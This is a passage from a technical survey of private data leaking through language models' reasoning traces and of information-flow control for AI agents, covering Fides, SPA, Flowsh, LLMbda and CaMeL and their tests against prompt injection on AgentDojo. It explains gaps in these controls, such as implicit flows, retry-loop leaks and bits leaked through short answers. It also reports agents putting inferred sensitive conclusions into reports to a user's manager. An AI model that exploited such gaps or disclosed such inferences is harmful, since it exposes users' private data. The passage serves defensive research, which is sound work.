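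These routes explain only some of the leaks in answers. When Green and colleagues classified 100 leaking answers, repeated reasoning accounted for 9.4% of the causes they identified. The most common cause, at 39.8%, was a model misjudging what the situation required.

### Keeping private data out of the trace

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to repeat personal data in its reasoning. Otroshi Shahreza added this instruction to the confidentiality rule, and it did not significantly reduce trace-only leaks for any model tested. The rate rose from 22% to 23% for Qwen3 8B and from 49% to 50% for Olmo 3.1 32B Think. The only significant change was an increase from 13% to 17% for Olmo 3 7B Think.

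Training works better. In *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) trained six small models to follow instructions about the trace itself, such as to reason in bullet points or in the voice of Albert Einstein. The training data was mainly maths problems and had no privacy content. Each model uses one set of adapter weights (a small add-on to the model) to write the trace and another to write the answer. The average score rose by 21.65 and 22.69 points on two privacy benchmarks, with a largest gain of 51.91 points, but some models became less useful. The score comes from string matching, so a trace that paraphrases the secret counts as private. *SALT* (2025) reduces leaks in the trace by adjusting the model's activations as it reasons.

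A system can also remove private data from the trace before the model answers. Green and colleagues let each model finish reasoning, replaced every private value in the trace with a placeholder, and then had the model write its answer. The share of answers without a leak rose by only 3.1 points on average, while usefulness fell by 8.1 points. For QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, the replacement did not make the answers more private.

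A further experiment suggests why. The profile described a user as "Female", and the researchers changed this to "Woman" throughout the trace, then checked which word the answer used. Most models tended to use the profile's wording, and QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 were the least influenced by the trace. The model can still attend to the original profile while it writes the answer, so removing a secret from the trace eliminates only one of the two sources it can draw on.

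Ahrend and colleagues compared five filters that check the output for private data before anyone sees it. One uses fixed patterns, such as an "@" for email addresses. Another is a statistical classifier based on word frequencies. The third, GLiNER2, is a model with 205 million parameters that finds names, numbers and similar items in text. The last two are general language models used as judges.

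The table gives averages over the six models whose output the filters checked. Recall is the share of leaks a filter catches. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of the filter's alarms that are correct. Risk-weighted F1 gives each high-risk type of data, such as credit card numbers, nine times the weight of a mild type, such as job titles.

| Filter | Recall | Risk-weighted F1 | Best filter for |
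| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed patterns | 0.41 | 0.63 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Statistical classifier | 0.32 | 0.31 | none |
| GLiNER2 | 0.56 | 0.84 | o3, Claude Opus |
| o4-mini as judge | 0.49 | 0.68 | none |
| Claude Opus as judge | 0.85 | 0.74 | Llama 3.3, Mixtral, Qwen3 |

No filter came first throughout, partly because they miss different things. The patterns match a card number by its digits but have no rule for a name or a job title. The Opus judge catches the most leaks but sometimes misses a high-risk item, which the weighted score penalises heavily. GLiNER2 misses more in total, but more of its misses are low-risk. Its lead over the Opus judge on the weighted score is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap.

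Detection also depends on the style of the trace. The Opus judge scored above 0.99 on Llama 3.3 and Mixtral but only 0.256 on DeepSeek-R1, where the fixed patterns did best with 0.637. Ahrend and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning puts the data in contexts that detectors don't recognise. Every leak in their study contains the original string, so only the surrounding text changes. Unfamiliar surrounding text would hinder a judge that relies on context more than it would hinder a rule that looks for digits.

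### Leaks without a restated secret

These filters look for a known item, but a model can also work out something sensitive that no document states. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 1,000 such cases. In its example, an agent prepares an expense report from a bank statement, a calendar, a contact list and a search history. A restaurant charge matches a lunch with a recruiter from a competitor, and the user has searched for "non-compete validity". The agent concludes that the user may be looking for another job and puts this in a report to the user's manager.

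The benchmark counts a leak when the text states or clearly implies the sensitive conclusion. Two language models make that decision, one as judge and one as reviewer, and a manual check of completion and leakage verdicts agreed with them 90.3% of the time. With reasoning turned on, four models leaked the conclusion in 81.4% of answers and 82.4% of traces. The averages are close, but the individual leaks often differ:

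| | Leak in the answer | No leak in the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Leak in the trace** | 2,855 | 440 |
| **No leak in the trace** | 402 | 303 |

Checking only the answers would miss the 440 cases (11.0%) in which only the trace leaked, while checking only the traces would miss 402 leaking answers. Reasoning made the answers somewhat safer, since the same four models leaked in 89.4% of answers with it turned off. Prompts that told the models to disclose only what the task required lowered the rate further, but only to 69.8% at best.

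These cases also show a limit of labels. If every tool result is labeled public, the report trivially satisfies noninterference because the context contains no secret. To forbid the conclusion, a designer would have to label at least one result secret, even though the agent needs it for the task.

Otroshi Shahreza found leaks without identifiers by comparing models' answers on pairs of records. The user asked a question whose answer depends on another person's record, such as the age difference between them or whether the other person has a mental-health diagnosis. The model answered once with the original record and once with a copy in which one field had been changed so that the correct answer was different. Without thinking, models got both answers right in 2% to 26% of pairs. With thinking, Qwen3 8B did so in 75% of pairs and Apertus 8B in 91%.

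Thinking made Qwen3 32B look safer on direct requests, cutting leaks from 13% to 1%, but the share of pairs with two correct answers rose from 25% to 69%. Otroshi Shahreza used greedy decoding, so two different answers to a pair directly violate noninterference, even if each answer is a single word.

Refusals also leaked information. With thinking on, Qwen3 32B refused the mental-health question for 75% of people with a psychiatric diagnosis and 25% of people without one. Someone who initially thought a person was as likely as not to have a diagnosis should raise that estimate to 75% after seeing a refusal.

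### What a restated secret proves

A search for restated secrets estimates how often the secret s appears in the output when the context contains s. Noninterference concerns how the whole distribution of outputs changes when s changes. The two are closely linked if s is hard to guess. A model that prints the correct 13-digit social security number would almost certainly not have printed those digits if the record had contained a different number, so the output shows an effect of the secret.

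The link is weaker for a secret that the model could have guessed, or inferred from public data as in the insulin example.

The trace-only leaks in Olmo 3.1 32B Think violate noninterference for someone who reads the logs, but for someone who sees only the answer, they do so only if changing the record changes the distribution of answers. The answer can also depend on private data that never appears in the trace, because the model generates the answer from the record as well as the trace.

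### A paired test

To measure interference, an auditor has to change the secret and observe what else changes. In *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels*, Lorup (2026) shows that simpler methods can do very badly. In Lorup's system, one role reasons privately and makes a public statement, and a second role checks it. Lorup compared a version that let the second role read the private reasoning with one that blocked this access.

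Counting four-word sequences used by both roles suggested 84% leakage even in the blocked version, mostly because both roles had worked out the same equations. Planting odd strings in the private reasoning and checking whether the second role repeated them gave 0% in both versions, because the model ignored the strings even when it could read them. Lorup then replaced the private reasoning with a block from another problem, kept the public statement fixed, and measured whether the second role's text became less likely. The text became less likely in 54.4% of cases in the open version and 13.6% in the blocked one.

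This swap changes all of the private reasoning, so it doesn't isolate one secret. To test the patient's assistant, an auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Decide what the observer sees, for example the email alone or the email and the trace.
2. Make two copies of a context that differ only in the diagnosis. If a policy permits the release of her fitness for work, choose two diagnoses with the same result. They should also have the same number of tokens, because Lorup found that a change in length shifts every later token and can alter the probabilities by itself.
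3. Run the assistant many times on each copy with its normal settings, and let it write a new trace every time. Reusing one trace would remove any effect that passes through the trace.
4. Train a classifier on half of the outputs to tell which diagnosis the context contained, and measure its accuracy on the other half.

If the two diagnoses are equally common in the test half, no classifier can have an expected accuracy above ½(1 + TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the two output distributions. An expected accuracy of *a* therefore implies that TV is at least 2*a* − 1. If the classifier is right on 560 of 1,000 test emails, the estimated lower bound on TV is 0.12. Allowing for sampling error, TV is at least about 0.07 with 95% confidence. The auditor has then shown interference without finding an email that states the diagnosis.

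A language model can replace the classifier. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) has a model guess which of two texts was written with a given secret word in mind. Each pair appears in both orders, which cancels any preference for the first or second text. The statistical test also checks for accuracy below chance, because reliably wrong guesses still show that the texts reveal information about the secret.

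The auditor also needs to keep the real confidentiality instructions in place and swap the value they protect. Fairoze and colleagues' decoder stayed close to chance on other numbers in the same context, so an audit that swapped one of those would have missed the leak. As a control, the auditor can run the whole procedure with the same diagnosis in both copies, which should give an accuracy of about 50%.

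Small effects take many runs to detect. For the gap of 0.02 in the earlier yes-or-no example, an auditor who doesn't know the two probabilities would need about 9,300 answers per diagnosis for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the outputs are whole emails, a classifier that fails to tell the diagnoses apart may have used the wrong features.

The auditor also has to choose which requests to test, and can miss leaks even when the secrets appear word for word. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, planted secrets in models and ran all 4,096 prompts in a test set. Thirty combinations of secret and model leaked on at least one prompt. An audit of 256 randomly chosen prompts would, on average, miss every leak in 41% of those combinations. They also proved that certifying that no prompt in a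 set causes a leak is co-NP-complete in general, so no efficient method works for every model unless P = NP.

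## Fides: labels on everything the model has read

A designer can treat everything a model writes as if it were derived from everything the model has read, and check that text before it leaves the system, instead of auditing the model for leaks. Fides, from Microsoft, applies this rule to agents, which are language models that call tools such as an email client or a database. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out Fides's rules and defines which leaks they prevent.

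### From the record to the email

An agent works in a loop. The model receives the conversation so far and either answers the user or asks for a tool call. Ordinary code outside the model makes the call, appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again. With the simplest labelling scheme that Costa and colleagues describe, the patient's request would go like this:

1. The patient asks for an email requesting leave next month. Her message and the system's instructions start out public.
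2. The model asks to read her record. The clinic's database returns the medication list, labeled public, and the diagnosis, labeled secret.
3. The code appends both to the conversation. The conversation's label is the join of the labels of all its messages, so it is now secret.
4. The model asks to send the employer an email that reads "I would like to take leave next month." A response takes the label of the whole conversation, so this text is secret.
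5. The code compares that label with the recipient before making the call. The employer may receive only public data, so the code blocks the email.

The blocked email contains nothing about her health. Label creep begins at step 3, when the diagnosis enters the conversation. It then affects everything the model writes, including a reply to the employer about parking. *GIF* (2026) calls this severe "overtaint". Costa and colleagues accept label creep in the basic scheme because nobody can propagate labels precisely through a language model, and the join is safe however the model behaves.

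A confidentiality label in Fides can also be a set of permitted readers, and the join of two such labels is their intersection. If the patient, the clinic and the employer may read one document, and only the patient and the clinic may read another, only the patient and the clinic may read text derived from both. Fides also tracks integrity labels, so a policy can block consequential actions, such as payments, once the model has read anything untrusted.

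### Hiding the diagnosis in a variable

Fides reduces label creep by keeping strict labels out of the conversation. When a tool returns an item whose label is stricter than the conversation's, Fides stores the item in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The medication list stays visible, the diagnosis becomes a name such as `#record.diagnosis#`, and the conversation stays public, so the email can go out. The model can still use the name in a later tool call, for example to send the diagnosis to a specialist. Fides then fills in the value with its secret label and applies the policy check as usual.

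For the leave request, this protects more than a label check does. The model receives the same text whether the diagnosis is diabetes or asthma, so nothing it writes can depend on which one it is.

That only works if the labels cover the structure of the data as well as its contents. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user wants to add a coworker to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. The model finds the channel by counting the hidden messages without reading them. Similarly, a list of hidden diagnoses reveals how many there are, unless the list itself has a secret label.

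Some requests need the hidden content. The model can call `inspect`, which copies a variable's value into the conversation and raises the conversation's label to match. It can also call `query_llm`, which sends the variable and a question to an isolated second model with no tools and stores the answer in a new variable. The first model can require a fixed format for the answer, such as true or false. Constrained decoding enforces the format by letting the second model choose only tokens that fit it.

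### One bit per answer

Suppose the employer asks whether the patient will be fit for work on the first of the month. The first model sends the diagnosis to the isolated model, which returns a Boolean (true or false). Once the first model inspects that value, the conversation is secret, but only a Boolean has entered it. Fides records this by making the format part of the label. It orders formats by how much information they can carry, with Booleans lowest, then choices from a fixed list, then free text. A policy can then let the employer receive text derived from a secret Boolean while blocking text derived from a secret string.

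As with any fixed-format release, the limit of one bit applies to each answer and not to the whole conversation. The join of two Boolean labels is again Boolean, although two answers together have four possible values. After 20 answers the label is still Boolean, and the employer may have seen any of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences. With S for the secret and A₁, …, A₂₀ for the answers,

I(S; A₁, …, A₂₀) ≤ H(A₁, …, A₂₀) ≤ 20 bits,

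where H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to record the answers. The full 20 bits get out if every question splits the remaining possibilities in half. Fourteen such questions identify any four-digit PIN, because 2¹⁴ = 16,384 is more than 10,000. Predictable answers reveal less. A question that gets a "yes" 90% of the time yields about 0.47 bits on average, so 20 independent questions of that kind would yield about 9.4 bits.

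A designer would have to count the answers about each secret to limit the total. Costa and colleagues note that the loop could check conditions on the whole history of labeled actions. A limit on this count could be one of those conditions.

### What explicit secrecy guarantees

The formal confidentiality guarantee is explicit secrecy. The definition concerns a data store that the tools read and write, with public and secret entries, and an adversary who sees every change to a public entry. The employer's inbox counts as public here. Starting from a store d₁, the agent makes a series of tool calls. Let g be the combined effect of those particular calls, as a function that can be applied to any store. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy if

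for every d₁, every partial run from d₁ with effect g, and every d₂ with the same public entries as d₁, the stores g(d₁) and g(d₂) have the same public entries.

Under explicit secrecy, the calls that the agent chose on d₁ are replayed on d₂, whereas under noninterference the agent would run again on d₂ and choose its own calls. Explicit secrecy can therefore hold even if an adversary can learn the secret from which calls the agent makes, or in what order.

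Suppose Fides has put two leave forms in variables because only the patient and her employer may read them. The model then inspects the diagnosis and emails the employer form A if it is diabetes and form B otherwise. The confidentiality check passes because the employer may read both forms and a variable keeps its own label when the code fills it in. Explicit secrecy also holds, because replaying "send form A" on a record with an asthma diagnosis still sends form A. But an employer who knows how the assistant chooses can tell from the form whether the diagnosis is diabetes.

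The replay also keeps the model's own words fixed, so explicit secrecy doesn't protect a secret that the model phrases itself. If the model inspects the diagnosis and types "She has diabetes" into an email, replaying that call on an asthma record sends the same sentence, so this isn't a leak under the definition as written. The label check is stricter and blocks the email, because the text inherits the conversation's secret label.

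Costa and colleagues chose the weaker guarantee of explicit secrecy because they consider noninterference too restrictive for agents. It would essentially forbid any tool call that might write public data after any call that might read secret data. They point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a tracker for Android phones, make the same compromise. Their model also excludes timing and the length of network packets.

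### Visible traces and random choices

The threat model assumes that adversaries don't directly observe the model's queries and responses and see only the effects of certain tool calls. A reasoning trace is part of a response, so the guarantee doesn't cover adversaries who can read the trace.

Fides could cover such readers if the designer treated the screen or log that receives the trace as another output channel and checked labels there. The trace would have the same label as the conversation, and would keep it when stored. Once the model had inspected the diagnosis, staff without clearance could not see any of its later traces, even one that discussed only dates. The standard loop doesn't check the final answer to the user either, because Costa and colleagues treat that answer as inconsequential. They add that a designer can move the check earlier if the answer does have consequences.

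The isolated model's answer may be a single Boolean, but if it is a reasoning model, it could write out the entire diagnosis in its trace before answering. The format limits only the answer, so the system has to delete the trace or store it as secret free text.

The formal model also assumes that the language model is deterministic, so the same conversation always produces the same response. Sampling breaks this assumption. One repair is to treat the random draws as an extra input and hold them fixed in the comparison, so that the property applies to each set of draws separately. The property would still not limit how much the diagnosis could change the probability of an action. If the assistant sent form A in 90% of runs for diabetes and 10% of runs for asthma, explicit secrecy would hold, but probabilistic noninterference would fail badly.

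### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 prompt-injection tasks in four simulated settings. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, both since superseded. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against Fides. With policy checks, no attacks succeeded against either, not counting cases that the benchmark misjudged or the policies allowed.

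The checks stopped many legitimate tasks as well. The table gives the share of tasks completed with o1 when there was no attack.

| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, checks | Fides, checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workspace | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

With checks on, Fides's task completion rate was 16 percentage points higher than the basic agent's on average, and 8 points higher with GPT-4o. Many of the banking failures were unavoidable because the tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but the policy doesn't let an agent schedule a payment after reading an untrusted file.

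We can learn little from the tests about how well Fides would protect the patient's diagnosis. Fides created variables only for untrusted data, not for confidential data, and the tests didn't use constrained decoding. The email policy allowed a message if either its recipients were permitted to read it or the agent had read only trusted data. An assistant that had read only the clinic's record could therefore have emailed the diagnosis to the employer. This policy is a version of robust declassification, so it doesn't prevent a model from disclosing the diagnosis by mistake.

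### Keeping only the labels that mattered

Variables keep secrets out of the conversation in advance. Another approach is to let the model read everything and then find out which documents it needed. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, proposed a method that Fides could use in place of the plain join:

1. The model writes a draft from the full context.
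2. For each less strict label, the system removes every document with a stricter one and measures how likely the model would be to write the same draft from the rest. The measure is perplexity, which is low when the model finds the text predictable.
3. The system keeps the least strict label for which perplexity rises by no more than a set tolerance, λ. If several unordered labels qualify, the application picks one.
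4. The model writes a new answer from the remaining documents alone. The system discards the draft and gives the new answer the less strict label.

For the patient's email, the system would remove the diagnosis and check whether "I would like to take leave next month" is still likely. If so, the model writes the email again without the diagnosis, and the result is public. If the draft asks for four weeks because of the diabetes, it becomes less likely without the diagnosis, and the secret label stays.

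Step 4 makes the method safe because the new answer comes from a model that hasn't seen the removed documents. If an earlier step misjudges which documents mattered, the answer may be worse, but that mistake won't put the diagnosis into it.

The main tests used Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters. In one test, each question came with 14 documents, each with its own label, which made 16,384 subsets. The method found exactly the right sets of documents for 85.9% of questions with either model. Asking the model which documents it had used worked for only 1.6% of questions with the smaller model and 12.7% with the larger one.

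News articles were harder. The smaller model relaxed the label in 57% of the cases where that was possible, and the larger one in 39%. In about a fifth of the relaxed cases, the method had dropped a label that the answer needed. On 40 agent conversations, it gave a less strict label than the baseline in more than 85% of cases. The news and agent tests used integrity labels, so they measured whether the method could discard untrusted sources, not whether it could discard secret ones.

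Siddiqui and colleagues say that the returned answer depends only on documents at or below its label. That is true of the writing step, but the system chooses the label by testing a draft based on the full context. For a context c with prompt x, write L′ for the chosen label and y′ for the new answer. Then

P(L′, y′ | c) = P(L′ | c) · P(y′ | x, documents at or below L′).

If L′ is public, the second factor is the same for diabetes and asthma, but the first can differ. Suppose a draft passes the test 95% of the time for asthma and 60% of the time for diabetes, and the system blocks any draft that fails. Suppose also that an employer thinks the two conditions are equally likely and knows the patient has asked for an email to be sent. If no email arrives, the employer should raise the probability of diabetes from 50% to 89%.

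The number of labels the system can choose from limits the leak. With two labels, the leak is at most one bit per request, but with the 16,384 combinations in the document test it could reach 14 bits. Repeated requests add to the total, as with the Boolean answers. The system could avoid the leak by choosing the label from public information alone, for example by always writing to the employer without the diagnosis, but it could then no longer adapt the label to what each answer needs.

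### A label for control flow

Fides doesn't track the label of the decision between form A and form B, so the choice can reveal the diagnosis. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, August 2026) tracks this label. In SPA, the model writes a complete plan before any tool runs, as in CaMeL, an earlier system that turns the user's request into a program. A SPA plan can contain only six kinds of step, including tool calls, conditions and loops, which makes it simple enough for a checker to trace every label before the plan runs.

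The checker keeps a program-counter label, pc, like the trackers for ordinary programs. For a condition p with label λ(p), it examines both branches under

pc′ = pc ⊔ λ(p),

and joins pc′ with the labels of the inputs to every step inside them. Here is the choice of form as a plan:

```
fit = isolated_model(diagnosis, "Fit for work?")
if fit: send(employer, form_A)
else:   send(employer, form_B)
```

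The condition is secret, so both `send` steps are secret, and SPA rejects the plan. SPA checks both branches, including the one that would not run, which closes the gap in the `weeks` program. The rejection doesn't reveal the diagnosis, because the planning model never sees tool results and the checker uses labels instead of values.

SPA also makes no exception for short answers. The isolated model's output always keeps the labels of its inputs, so the assistant can't tell the employer anything about the patient's fitness. Results stored for later requests keep their labels too. The planning model receives only a description of each stored result, and a plan has to load the value explicitly, which restores the label.

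One implicit leak remains because SPA stops the whole plan if a tool fails or a value has the wrong format. If a step that processes the diagnosis fails only for diabetes, a public email scheduled after it never goes out, and its absence reveals the diagnosis. The program-counter label doesn't cover this because the email isn't inside a branch.

On AgentDojo, with the small model GPT-5.4 nano, SPA completed 53.0% of tasks without the label checks and 29.0% with them. Attacks succeeded only 0.4% of the time without the checks, because planning first already stops most injections. With the checks, none succeeded in 949 runs. The checker rejected about half of all plans, mostly because they passed untrusted tool results to tools that require trusted input. Girrens and Wang suggest labelling individual fields or adding explicit endorsement steps to recover some of the lost tasks.

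### One label for a whole command

A plan of six simple steps is easy to analyse, but many agents run arbitrary programs through a command line. Flowsh, a shell for agents from November 2026, tracks labels there. Several of its designers also built Fides. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, run each command in a sandbox and observe which files it opens and which servers it contacts. The command gets a single label:

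label = agent's conversation ⊔ arguments ⊔ files opened ⊔ servers contacted.

Flowsh checks this label before it forwards a network request. It holds file changes until the command ends, then checks them against the final label. If a check fails, it asks the user for approval. New labels stay attached to the files, so a later session that reads a file written from the diagnosis inherits the secret label.

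With a single label, everything a script sends after opening the diagnosis counts as secret, whichever branch it takes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this overstates the flow of secret information. A file counts as read even if the command only opens it, and a file that the script wrote *before* opening the diagnosis still gets the secret label. Tracking individual values would require analysis or instrumentation specific to each programming language.

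Flowsh was tested with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, each run three times. With an ideal user answering the approval requests, the agent completed 88.2% of runs and needed 1.2 approvals per completed task. A permissive sandbox that requested approval for every call it couldn't guarantee reached 96.1% but needed 6.7 approvals.

When nobody was available to approve anything, completion with Flowsh fell to 58.8%, and all 40 attacks failed. Label creep mostly affected tasks that combined confidential and untrusted data. Of 27 such runs, the agent completed 21 with approvals and 6 without. Runs that used only trusted data all succeeded, but the network policy in these tests, like the email policy for Fides, let trusted agents send confidential data anywhere. Removing that permission would also catch a model's own disclosures, but it would lead to more approval requests.

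Flowsh keeps the assumption that adversaries can't see the model's queries and responses, so it doesn't cover people who read a reasoning trace either. It also still joins every label in the agent's conversation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and security companies, says label propagation through language models "remains an open problem" and that for now one can only assume the union of the input labels. It proposes three ways to do better: measure how much information each input contributes, change or remove inputs and observe the effect on the agent's actions, or trace the influence of inputs through the model's internal computation.

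## LLMbda: a noninterference proof for agent programs

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Like Fides, it assumes that anything a model writes could depend on everything the model has read. Fides guarantees only explicit secrecy, but LLMbda also tracks implicit flows. Its designers proved that LLMbda programs satisfy a form of noninterference, and they wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The interpreter that runs LLMbda programs and calls the model is itself a Lean function, so the theorems apply directly to the code that runs.

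### Conversations with labels

LLMbda is based on the lambda calculus, a minimal language that builds everything from functions. It adds a conversation, which is the list of messages the model will read, and gives the whole conversation one label. A program can do four things with it:

- `send` adds a message. The conversation's label becomes the join of its old label and the message's label.
- `recv` samples a reply from the model, adds it to the conversation and runs it as code. The code can be as simple as `true` or a string. The result gets a label at least as strict as the conversation's.
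- `fork` runs part of the program on a copy of the conversation, then restores the original and keeps only the result.
- `clear` empties the conversation and resets its label to the program-counter label.

Writing `@` before a message sends it and receives the reply. In the simplest label scheme, a value can be marked S for secret, U for untrusted, both or neither. A value with no mark is public and trusted.

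The following program uses a fork to query the model about the patient's fitness for work, then prompts the model for a sentence to send to her employer. It leaves out error handling.

```
let diagnosis = {S}:"diabetes" in
let fit = fork (
  let _ = clear in
  @"Is someone with {diagnosis} fit for office work? Reply true or false.") in
let note = @"Write one sentence asking for leave next month." in
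send_email employer note
```

| Step | Label of the value | Conversation's label afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Define `diagnosis` | secret | public |
| Clear the copy inside the fork | – | public (copy) |
| Send the question, which contains the diagnosis | secret | secret (copy) |
| Receive the reply, `true` | secret | secret (copy) |
| End the fork and define `fit` | secret | public (original) |
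| Receive `note` | public | public |

The function `send_email` can check the label of the text before it adds the email to the outgoing messages. It would accept `note` and reject `fit`. Without the fork, the question about diabetes would have stayed in the conversation, and `note` would have been secret too.

Now suppose the programmer adds a line before `note`:

```
let _ = if fit then @"Mention that she is fit for work." else () in
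```

Inside this branch, the program-counter label is secret. LLMbda stops any program that tries to add to a conversation whose label is less strict than the program-counter label. If the interpreter instead made the conversation secret, an unfit patient's conversation would stay public, because the branch would never run. The email could then go out, and its lack of any mention of fitness would reveal that she is unfit.

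This prevents the conversation from leaking the secret, but stopping the program also leaks information. The program stops before sending an email if the patient is fit but finishes if the patient is unfit, so an employer expecting the email can tell whether the patient is fit.

### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee permits leaks of this last kind, which is why its name begins with "termination-insensitive". Write P(y | c) for the probability that a program finishes with public result y when its data is c. These probabilities can add up to less than 1 because some runs get stuck or loop forever. Termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference is equivalent to this condition:

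for all c ≈ c′, Σ max(P(y | c), P(y | c′)) ≤ 1, summed over all public results y.

Two secrets may give different probabilities only to the extent that unfinished runs can account for the difference. The assistant in the example answers "yes" with probability 0.62 for diabetes and 0.60 for asthma, and otherwise answers "no". It fails the condition because the larger probabilities, 0.62 for "yes" and 0.40 for "no", add up to 1.02, which is more than 1. If the asthma runs instead gave "yes" with probability 0.60, "no" with 0.38 and got stuck in the remaining 2%, the sum would be exactly 1 and the condition would hold.

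When every run finishes, the condition is the same as ordinary probabilistic noninterference. Otherwise, Garby and colleagues prove that the distance between the two distributions of finished results is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. If a program gets stuck in at most 1% of runs for either diagnosis, the distance is at most 0.01. For an observer who also notices missing results, the same condition implies that the distance is at most the larger of the two probabilities.

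A single run can therefore reveal at most one bit through termination, provided the observer sees nothing until the run ends. If emails went out during the run, a program could go through a list of diagnoses, email the employer before checking each one, and get stuck at the correct one. The number of emails would then identify the diagnosis. In LLMbda's tests, tools only edit a record of the outside world, and other code applies the changes after the program ends. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't cover general interaction with external data and tools.

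The first version of LLMbda, from February 2026, assumed that the model was deterministic, as Fides does. Its theorem required two runs to produce the same public result whenever both finished. The theorem also excluded some programs that test labels while they run. The July version samples every model reply and covers the whole language. For a deterministic model, the new condition is equivalent to the old one.

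### Why the theorem holds

The proof introduces an imaginary interpreter that skips any code controlled by a secret and continues with a blank secret value. Three facts about it are enough:

1. Every public result is at least as likely with the skipping interpreter as with the real one. Code controlled by a secret can't change anything public, so skipping it loses no public results. Skipping also removes the chance of getting stuck there.
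2. The skipping interpreter gives the same probabilities for diabetes and asthma. A public conversation contains the same messages in both cases, so the model's replies have the same distribution. Replies in a secret conversation are secret, so they can't affect public results.
3. The skipping interpreter's probabilities add up to at most 1.

The first two facts imply that one set of probabilities is an upper bound for both diagnoses. So for each result, the larger of the two real probabilities can't exceed that bound, and by the third fact the sum can't exceed 1.

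A separate theorem shows that if every reply is an independent sample from a distribution that depends only on the conversation so far, the running interpreter's results have exactly the distribution that the noninterference theorem describes.

### Endorsement and the insulated theorem

Strict integrity tracking prevents some useful tasks. If the employer's email proposes a date for a meeting, the date is untrusted, and a calendar tool that requires trusted input will reject it. LLMbda's `endorse` operation gives such a value a more trusted label. It can't make a secret public, and the new label can't be more trusted than the program-counter label. If the model builds code out of untrusted text, that code runs with an untrusted program-counter label, so any `endorse` inside it has no effect.

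The insulated theorem shows that endorsement doesn't weaken confidentiality. Each label has an integrity part and a confidentiality part, and relaxing one leaves noninterference intact for the other. A program that endorses the employer's date therefore keeps its confidentiality guarantee for the diagnosis, even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted text.

The theorem also covers the reverse case, in which a designer adds an operation that makes secret values public. The integrity guarantee would still hold, but the confidentiality guarantee would not. Telling the patient's employer that she is fit for work requires such an operation. The theorem would not show that the program had released only that fact, so it can't replace noninterference modulo a released fact.

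One endorsement can also lead to others. If a program endorses an attacker's text and then generates code from it, that code runs as trusted and can endorse more. Garby and colleagues offer a wrapper that marks every endorsed value and prevents marked values from being endorsed again.

Another wrapper accepts only values from a fixed list of n items, which should limit an attacker's influence to log₂ n bits per endorsement. It has to endorse the value before checking the list, because checking first would mean branching on an untrusted value, and an `endorse` inside that branch would do nothing. Garby and colleagues have not proved exactly what either wrapper guarantees.

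### Two leaks in CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also runs agent programs with labels. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it as an instance of the dual-LLM pattern, in which one model plans the task and never reads untrusted data, while another reads untrusted data and can't call tools. CaMeL's planning model writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program, records the sources and permitted readers of each value, and checks them before each tool call. CaMeL has no noninterference proof, and Garby and colleagues found two ways for a secret to get past its tracking.

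The first is the skipped assignment from the `weeks` program. If the patient has asthma, CaMeL never runs the assignment, so `weeks` keeps its public label and the email can go out.

LLMbda avoids this because its variables never change. The programmer has to write `let weeks = if diagnosis == "diabetes" then 4 else 2`, and `weeks` is secret whichever branch runs. The conversation is the only thing that can change during a run, which is why it needs the rule that stopped the earlier program.

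The second leak uses CaMeL's retry loop. When a program fails, the loop has the planning model write another one. The following program fails only for diabetes:

```
if diagnosis == "diabetes":
    raise ValueError
send_email(employer, "I would like to take leave next month.")
```

The diagnosis now determines whether a second program runs, but the new program starts as if nothing secret had influenced it. If it sends a differently worded email, the employer can tell which diagnosis the patient has. Hiding the error message doesn't help, because the retry itself carries the information. Each run releases one bit, so further runs that test other parts of a secret can release all of it.

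The first leak depends on an assignment that didn't run, and the second on a decision made by code outside the interpreter. The tracker covers neither, so both leaks would remain even if every value the program computed were labeled correctly.

In LLMbda, programmers write the retry loop in the language itself, so the interpreter tracks it like any other code. A program can't catch an information-flow error, because it could then use the error as information. The agent that Garby and colleagues tested instead practises on made-up data, retries there if needed, and then runs its final plan once on the real data. That run can still get stuck, which reveals one bit, but the failure doesn't trigger another attempt.

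*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes much of the difficulty of obtaining strong guarantees to Python's exceptions and its ability to inspect running code. It recommends a smaller language with bounded loops and simple, explicit conditions. SPA's six-step plans come close to this. LLMbda is also small, but its loops are unrestricted, so its theorem must account for runs that never finish.

### Results on AgentDojo

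Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in LLMbda, using the same division between two models as CaMeL. They tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2, Qwen3.7-plus and MiMo-v2.5. They paired each of the 16 tasks with nine prompt injections and ran each of the 144 combinations three times with each model. Two attacks succeeded in the 1,296 runs.

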